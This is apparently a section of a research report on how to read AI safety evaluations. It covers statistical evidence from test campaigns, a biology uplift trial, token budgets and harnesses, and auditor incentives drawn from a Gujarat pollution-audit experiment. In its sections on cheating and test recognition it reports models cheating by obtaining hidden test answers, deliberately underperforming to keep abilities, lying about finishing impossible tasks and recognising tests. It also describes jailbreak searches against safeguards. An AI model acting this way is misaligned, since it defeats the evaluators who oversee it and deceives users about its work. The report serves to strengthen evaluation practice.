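When a campaign fails to draw harm from a model, the likelihood ratio is the chance of failing against an unsafe model divided by the chance of failing against a safe one. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, that ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. One failure would then lower the chance that a model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A fixed set of prompts that draws harm at rates of 0.1% from unsafe models and 0.05% from safe ones would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence.

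Now suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones, perhaps because its scoring counts harmless answers as harmful. One failed campaign then lowers the chance of elevated risk only from 50% to 40%. Five such failures provide less evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign, yet both campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone cannot distinguish them. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration and did not measure them.

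To estimate how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe models, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model that definitely has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures work on them. The success rate against safe models is harder to estimate, because evaluators would need models they already know are safe. Even good estimates will overstate the evidence if the model under test recognises the test and behaves differently from the control.

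### What counts as one trial

All of these figures assume independent trials, so evaluators can't simply count each prompt as a trial. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest.

The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.58% to roughly 2%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly.

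Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes a similar problem. In its 2023 tests of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users see individual responses, but the rate per response is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

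When an expert attacks a model, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it involves 100 messages, each adapted to the previous answer. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. Counting every message as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence from a failed attack.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests that could settle the question.

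### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied the calculations to eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed at a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%, since the largest has 2,100.

The suites are worse at comparing models. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference is 22.6% with AdvBench, 18.7% with HarmBench, and 59.3% with SafetyBench, the largest suite. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. A developer therefore needs far more testing to claim that it halved a 1% harm rate than to claim that the rate is below 1%.

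The audit uses only the size of each suite and assumed harm rates. It includes XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would put no limit on the rate of harmful outputs, however many prompts the suite contained.

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers, the latest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Developers could publish most of this information without running more tests.

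### When "no significant difference" is not a pass

Trials with human participants can produce a different kind of null result, in which a group with AI does no better than a group without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The trial used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work to test whether AI helps novices with the steps needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence.

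In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 used AI models and the internet, and 76 used the internet alone. The participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

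The primary endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

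The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even if AI had doubled the odds, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

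Other results suggest some benefit. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the difference became statistically significant when the researchers counted only those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a benefit at 85.5%.

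To conclude that AI gives no dangerous help, researchers would have to decide how much help is dangerous and then show that the whole interval lies below that amount. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Both intervals have an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial is decent evidence that those models don't give novices a fivefold uplift, but it can't rule out a twofold one.

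*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the size of an effect with its interval, not only whether it is significant, which would make readers less likely to mistake "not significant" for a pass. It also sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. The stricter level makes sense when the main worry is a false discovery, but in a safety trial of the same size it would make real uplift even harder to detect, and anyone who treated "not significant" as a pass would issue more false passes.

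### How long the result lasts

The participants mostly used models available in June 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the most capable models.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, gives a specific reason for caution. It examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments before assembling them. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

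But many of those 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29). The researchers attribute part of the null result to bad advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial could therefore find more uplift even if novices' practical skills had not improved.

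No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cites the 153-person trial for its evidence on laboratory work. Newer studies have tested work on computers or on paper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The effect was large, but none of the tasks required laboratory skills.

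*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either an unreleased model or ordinary internet search. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers set their criteria in advance and confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. The lack of confirmed uplift for the other three types is more reassuring if the study could have missed only small effects.

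Laboratory trials are slow compared with model releases. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the 153-person trial, wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. He limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards if a later trial finds a problem.

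### Testing until the model passes

Repeating a test adds evidence only if the developer takes every attempt into account. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test. The chance that it fails five independent attempts is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it has about a 67% chance of passing at least once. A developer that allows up to five attempts and reports only the first pass will usually report a false pass.

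Repeated attempts can undo much of the benefit of testing. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 20 of the 100 dangerous ones passed a single test. With up to five attempts each, 67 of them would pass, as would nearly all the safe models, and 7% of passes would be false. That is slightly worse than the effect of pressure in the same example, even though nobody has altered a score.

A developer may have good reasons to test again, such as a bug in the test or a change to the model. If the change fixed the problem, the later pass deserves more weight than the earlier fail. But retesting only after a fail gives unsafe models extra chances to pass by luck, and the developer can't tell from the pass alone whether the fix worked.

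Real attempts are rarely fully independent. A model that failed because it has a consistent weakness will probably fail again, which makes 67% too high. Changing the prompts or the scoring between attempts can make the results less alike, and so make a lucky pass more likely.

Requiring five passes out of five has the opposite effect. The unsafe model's chance of passing falls to 0.03%, but a safe model with a 90% chance of passing each attempt has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Kaur recommends that developers register their sampling strategy and decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy a model. If that plan fixes the number of attempts and the developer publishes every result, readers can work out how strongly a pass indicates that the model is safe.

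## How the test setup and the model's behaviour change the verdict

A developer that publishes every attempt still has to decide how to run and score each one, and those choices can reverse a verdict. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.5 on 11 long hacking challenges around its release in April 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, the model solved seven of them, but its average success rate was 26%. If the threshold were solving half of the challenges, GPT-5.5 would be above it if one success per challenge were enough, but below it if the evaluator averaged over all attempts.

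Scoring by whether any attempt succeeds makes sense if an attacker can easily try again, while scoring by the average across attempts makes more sense if a failed attempt would alert the target.

Seven features of a test commonly distort verdicts. The table gives the error each one usually causes in tests for a dangerous capability, where a low score means a pass.

| Feature of the test | Usual error | How evaluators check for it |
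|---|---|---|
| Weak harness | False pass | Try different harnesses on practice tasks before the scored test |
| Small budget | False pass | Raise the budget and see whether the score still rises |
| Refusals | False pass | Count them, or test a version of the model that refuses less |
| Contamination (the model has already seen the tasks or answers) | False fail | Use new or private tasks, and check whether the model already knows their details |
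| Broken tasks | Either | Have people attempt the tasks, and read the model's runs |
| Reward hacking | False fail | Flag suspicious runs with software, then have people review them |
| Evaluation awareness | False pass | Read the model's reasoning, and compare versions of the test |

Contamination, where a model has seen the benchmark during training, can cause a false pass or a false fail, depending on the claim being tested. In a test of safeguards, it can cause a false pass because the model may have learned to refuse the benchmark's harmful requests and few others.

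### How much the model may spend

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (small chunks of text) that a model may read and write during a task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Raising the cap on these ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still rising at 100 million.

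AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an even larger effect on a set of shorter hacking tasks. AISI measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. At 80% reliability, the most capable models have a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Any threshold between two and 14 hours would therefore give these models opposite verdicts at the two token budgets.

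A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the budget at 10 million would have recorded every model as failing, including those that can complete the attack.

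Larger token budgets raise scores on some benchmarks but barely change them on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly with far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though this figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, also rose by only 0.3 points with a much larger budget.

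Before issuing a "below" verdict, an evaluator needs to know whether the model's score has stopped rising as its token budget grows. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. But a level score does not prove that the model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different harness, or a different way of using the same tokens, might still produce gains.

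Several short runs may be a better use of tokens than one long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets they improved less than they would have with independent fresh attempts.

Newer models benefit more from large token budgets. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, progress in hacking is about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. A small budget can therefore make two models look closer in ability than they are, which matters when a verdict rests on comparison with an earlier model, as Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5 partly did.

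For misuse, a sensible budget is the most that the attacker could afford. Tests for a criminal group and for a government would need different budgets and could produce different verdicts. The price of tokens falls over time, so a pass can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

### Harnesses, feedback and refusals

The harness affects how well a model uses its budget. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important information from a long run as the record grows. An evaluator who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

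Feedback during a test can raise a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The extra submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the test harness marked each answer right or wrong. Whether a safety test should give such feedback depends on the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an exploit works, while someone trying to make a biological weapon may have to wait for ambiguous laboratory results.

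Their main analysis also counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user without expertise might not know which answer to keep, so counting any right submission could overstate how much the model helps them.

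The result of a safeguard test also depends on the attacker's setup. OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks that would work on GPT-5.6 Sol across many kinds of request. Its best attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the protections, but the 0% applies only to that attack. AISI's experts, who could see more of the safeguards than an ordinary attacker, found other general jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones they reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A developer that relied on the automated result alone could have issued a false pass.

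Refusals are part of what a safeguard test measures, but they distort a capability test. If a model refuses half of the dangerous tasks, its low score is weak evidence of what it could do for someone who got round the refusals. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a version that refused fewer hacking requests. CAISI's experts probed the release version and switched to the other one when they met a refusal. Reports should also state how many samples refusals affected, as OpenAI recommends in its playbook.

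### Contamination and broken tasks

Contamination produces a false fail when a model repeats a memorised answer and the evaluator mistakes this for skill. Models with web access can also find answers during the test. The usual remedies are private or newly written tasks, such as the 20 recent vulnerabilities that OpenAI assembled for Astra. However, outsiders cannot check private tasks for errors.

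Mistakes in tasks are common. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors. An impossible task lowers the model's score and makes a false pass more likely, while a task that accidentally exposes its answer raises the score and makes a false fail more likely. If a suite contains both, the errors may partly cancel out, but an evaluator who has not checked the tasks has no reason to expect this.

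A task can also work as designed without testing the skill of interest. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computer systems. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges.

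### When the model cheats

METR's time horizons show how much results depend on the way reward hacking is scored. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. METR first adjusts the harness on practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Software and staff look for signs of reward hacking, and several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to rescore them. METR then fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's time horizon at 50% reliability.

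GPT-5.4's success rate initially implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and removing them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook. With a 10-hour threshold, the model would have failed before the review and passed after it.

No way of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's runs gave a reliable answer. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In some runs, it obtained information about hidden tests or answers.

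METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column applies an invented threshold of 40 hours to each estimate.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fail |

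Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly. Discarding these attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

The intervals make the verdicts look even weaker. The standard method's interval reaches 40 hours, so even the pass is borderline. When METR discards the cheating attempts, the interval runs from far below the threshold to far above it, which fits a verdict of "cannot be ruled out" better than a demonstrated fail.

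METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so no scoring rule could make this suite suitable for a 40-hour threshold, and an evaluator would need more long tasks.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is reasonable, but the trend is least useful for judging a model that departs from it.

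Cheating also affects how evaluators judge a model's behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse conduct. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A test that finds little or no misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret without access to the developer's internal systems.

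### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. Its tests gave the model evidence that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%.

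On these figures, GPT-5.5 showed almost no sign of underperforming. But in 52% of the third set's samples with the incentive, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it was treating the task as a possible test of its alignment. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples without the incentive. OpenAI reports that these signs appeared in 22.1% of samples across all of Apollo's tests, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4.

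The difference between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive let the model recognise that it was being tested. This is a problem for the whole method, because an evaluator has to give the model a reason to underperform, and an obvious reason makes the situation look artificial.

The result still rules out the possibility that GPT-5.5 underperformed whenever it failed to recognise a test. If it had, it should have given many wrong answers in the 48% of samples without clear signs of recognition. Only 0.4% of all answers were wrong, so even if all of them came from those samples, the error rate there would be below 1%. The main remaining doubt is that a model can recognise a test without writing this down.

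A pass here is therefore evidence that GPT-5.5 performs as well as it can in tests like these, including many that it identifies as possible tests. It is weaker evidence that the model would do the same if it were confident that nobody was checking.

A model's suspicions about a test can also be wrong. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol completely misjudged the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. OpenAI writes that in another, the model's accuracy did not fall when it had a reason to answer wrongly. An evaluator can't simply discard the samples that mention a test and treat the rest as natural behaviour, because the model may be reacting to a test it has only imagined.

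GPT-5 sometimes underperformed deliberately in 2025 to avoid losing abilities, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. The later results may mean that newer models have better dispositions, or that they are better at working out what the evaluator wants. *A Science of Scheming*, a page that collects Apollo's findings, cites its July 2026 paper, which found that reinforcement learning in real model development increases reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes its grader will reward, so it could pass a behavioural test without having the disposition the test is meant to detect.

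Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. If awareness of being tested mainly makes models behave better, the rate outside tests could be higher than 29%, but the finding that the model sometimes lies would still hold.

Evaluators can also decline to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no reason in its summary. It did publish its finding on Meta's Muse Spark, even though it found more evaluation awareness in that model than in any it had tested before.

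### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI argues that evaluators should choose the harness to fit the claim they want to support, and it distinguishes three such claims.

| Claim | Recommended setup | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task when strongly elicited | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the effort and cost, and why it is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
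| Model A outperforms model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a set chosen in advance | The shared setup, its cost and its known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, and the harness and budget behind it |

METR uses a small set of standard harnesses so that it can compare models fairly, but these harnesses may not elicit the best performance from any one model. A developer would therefore be wrong to quote such a result as the upper limit of a model's ability. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a lower bound.

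OpenAI also wants reports to explain how evaluators checked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases affected the score. It recommends reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure it. Even at a success rate of only 5%, an attacker paying $10 per attempt would spend about $200 per success on average.

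OpenAI has an interest in how outside evaluators test its models. Much of its advice goes against its obvious interest in keeping a model below a threshold, since stronger elicitation makes that harder. But the incentive is mixed, because high capability scores also help sell models.

Other parts of the playbook need more caution. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. This makes sense because many users will work through Codex, but evaluators who used nothing else would depend on software that OpenAI controls. OpenAI also rightly warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. However, a developer could use the same argument to dismiss a successful attack, and the playbook does not settle who decides what a realistic attacker can spend.

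The playbook does not settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, and it allows exceptions to disclosure for security and confidentiality. But readers don't have to trust OpenAI to accept the playbook's central advice, because McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, independently recommend that evaluators report performance across a range of budgets, state which methods they chose, and compare models at matching budgets.

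### Fixing the rules before the test

Reporting the setup lets readers see which choices an evaluator made, but not whether they made them after seeing the scores. Two harnesses, two budgets and three ways of scoring cheating give 12 possible results for one model. A developer that is free to choose among them afterwards can report a pass if any one of the 12 falls below the threshold. This resembles retesting until the model passes, and changing the scoring does not require a new run.

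Fixing the rules in advance removes most of this freedom. A complete plan would specify the model version, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts, the threshold, and how to score refusals, broken tasks and cheating. A developer could still choose favourable rules at the start, but without knowing which ones would produce a pass, and outsiders could object before there was a result.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a fixed scoring rule is not enough. METR's standard method produced the lowest of the three estimates, 11.3 hours. A developer could have quoted that number and correctly said that METR had followed its usual rule, while leaving out that METR did not trust the result. METR guarded against this by publishing all three estimates with its reasons for doubt.

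A better plan would also include a rule for when reasonable scoring methods disagree. The rule could, for example, count a model as above the threshold if any of the agreed methods puts it there. GPT-5.6 Sol would then fail in the 40-hour example. This would produce more false fails, which may be acceptable if failing leads to stricter safeguards but is harder to justify if it leads to a ban.

No plan can anticipate every form of cheating or every broken task, so evaluators need room to depart from it. They can limit the harm of doing so by publishing the results under both the original rule and the revised one.

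Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and found no broad protocol that evaluators apply consistently to the most capable models, although they describe the benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT as standardising important parts of safety and refusal testing. Organisations differ in the attackers they assume, the number of attempts they allow and how they judge answers. Ulurmak and Kurban call for evaluators to set the number of attempts beforehand and to tie each result to a fixed version of the model.

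In a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without its uncertainty interval, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would look well below 40 hours.

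## What other industries show about testers paid by the tested

Rules fixed in advance limit what an evaluator can choose after seeing the scores. But the evaluator still has to apply the rules, judge the doubtful cases and write the report, and may want more work from the same developer. The best evidence on how this incentive affects verdicts comes from industries where clients have long paid for their own audits, ratings and inspections.

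### What commissioning pressure is

Commissioning pressure is an evaluator's incentive to favour a particular verdict because the party commissioning the evaluation controls something the evaluator wants, such as fees, future work or access. The cleanest test of its effect would be to give the same evaluator the same evidence but change who commissions the evaluation. If the verdict changed, pressure would be the likely reason.

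Fraud means knowingly reporting something false. Pressure can lead to fraud, but so can laziness, as when a tester invents readings to avoid a trip. Pressure can also change a verdict without any false statement, if the evaluator picks the milder of two defensible interpretations. Incompetence also causes errors, but these should not consistently favour the client.

An evaluator with an unconscious bias sincerely believes their own skewed verdict. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

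### When shading a verdict pays

Suppose an evaluator has found that a model fails, and is tempted to report a pass. Let L be the future income the evaluator expects to lose by reporting the fail, q the chance that someone catches the false pass, and F the penalty if they do. Shading the verdict pays when:

L > q × F

Suppose the developer's future work is worth $400,000 in profit to the tester, and reporting a fail cuts the chance of getting it from 80% to 30%. The expected loss from reporting a fail, L, is then half of $400,000, or $200,000. If the penalty is $2 million and the chance of being caught is 2%, the expected penalty is $40,000, so the tester expects to make more money by shading the verdict.

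If an independent agency back-checks one verdict in five by repeating the measurement, and detects three-quarters of the false passes it checks, the chance of a false pass being caught rises to at least 15%.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from reporting a fail | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator, no back-checks | $200,000 | 2% | $40,000 | Yes |
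| Same, with back-checks | $200,000 | 15% | $300,000 | No |
| Same, with back-checks but a penalty of only $500,000 | $200,000 | 15% | $75,000 | Yes |
| Outside body assigns and pays the evaluator, no back-checks | $0 | 2% | $40,000 | Only with a bribe above $40,000 |

With the $2 million penalty, shading results is no longer profitable once the chance of being caught reaches 10%. Back-checks do little if the penalty is small. Outside assignment removes the tester's fear of losing the client, but the client could still offer a bribe. Adding back-checks to outside assignment would raise the bribe needed from $40,000 to $300,000.

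The model assumes that the evaluator knows the verdict is false and cares only about money. Many evaluators would report the fail anyway. But clients who can choose their evaluator may switch to a more lenient one, so a pass can become easier to get even if no evaluator changes its standards.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

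Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

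Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors were often skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

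- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to back-check 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

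Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the usual system. The auditors of those plants did not know their readings might be checked, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare both groups' readings with independent ones.

The table shows what they found. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they combine regression estimates.

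| Share of readings | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants, within the limit according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne particles, just below the limit according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles, just below the limit according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, back-checks found about 44% of readings over the limit, but auditors reported only about 15%. The auditors had therefore turned about two thirds of the fails into passes, and roughly a third of the passes they reported were false. The earlier example of 1,000 AI models assumed that pressure would turn half of the fails into passes.

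The back-check readings did not cluster just below the limit as the audit readings did. In the back-checks, 59% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, compared with 7% in the audits. Clustering alone does not prove that anyone lied, because plants might do only as much cleaning as the law demands, or the regulator might have set the limit where most plants could just meet it. But either explanation should have produced the same clustering in the back-checks.

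Plants may have caused part of the gap by running their pollution controls specially for the audit, since they knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would happen. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test poses a similar problem. Preparing for audits would not explain why the new rules changed the reports, since auditors scheduled their visits in advance under both systems.

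The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest firms. It was incomplete, because some particle readings still clustered just below the limit.

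Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because of less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to this estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to act against after an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

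Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual elements, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. With only 473 plants, testing each element separately would not have produced useful estimates. The timing provides some weaker evidence. Auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, so the package had an effect before pay depended on accuracy.

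The auditors' reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the payments helped. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise when the payments began. They had also shown auditors how the payment formula scored their first-year readings, and this feedback may have had an effect by itself.

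Higher fees, checks on auditors' work and random assignment probably depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but never checked can go on inventing readings. If someone checks the work but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

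So the experiment supports the package as a whole, but it is weak evidence for any one element alone, such as paying AI evaluators from a central fund while developers still choose them.

### Bond ratings and car inspections

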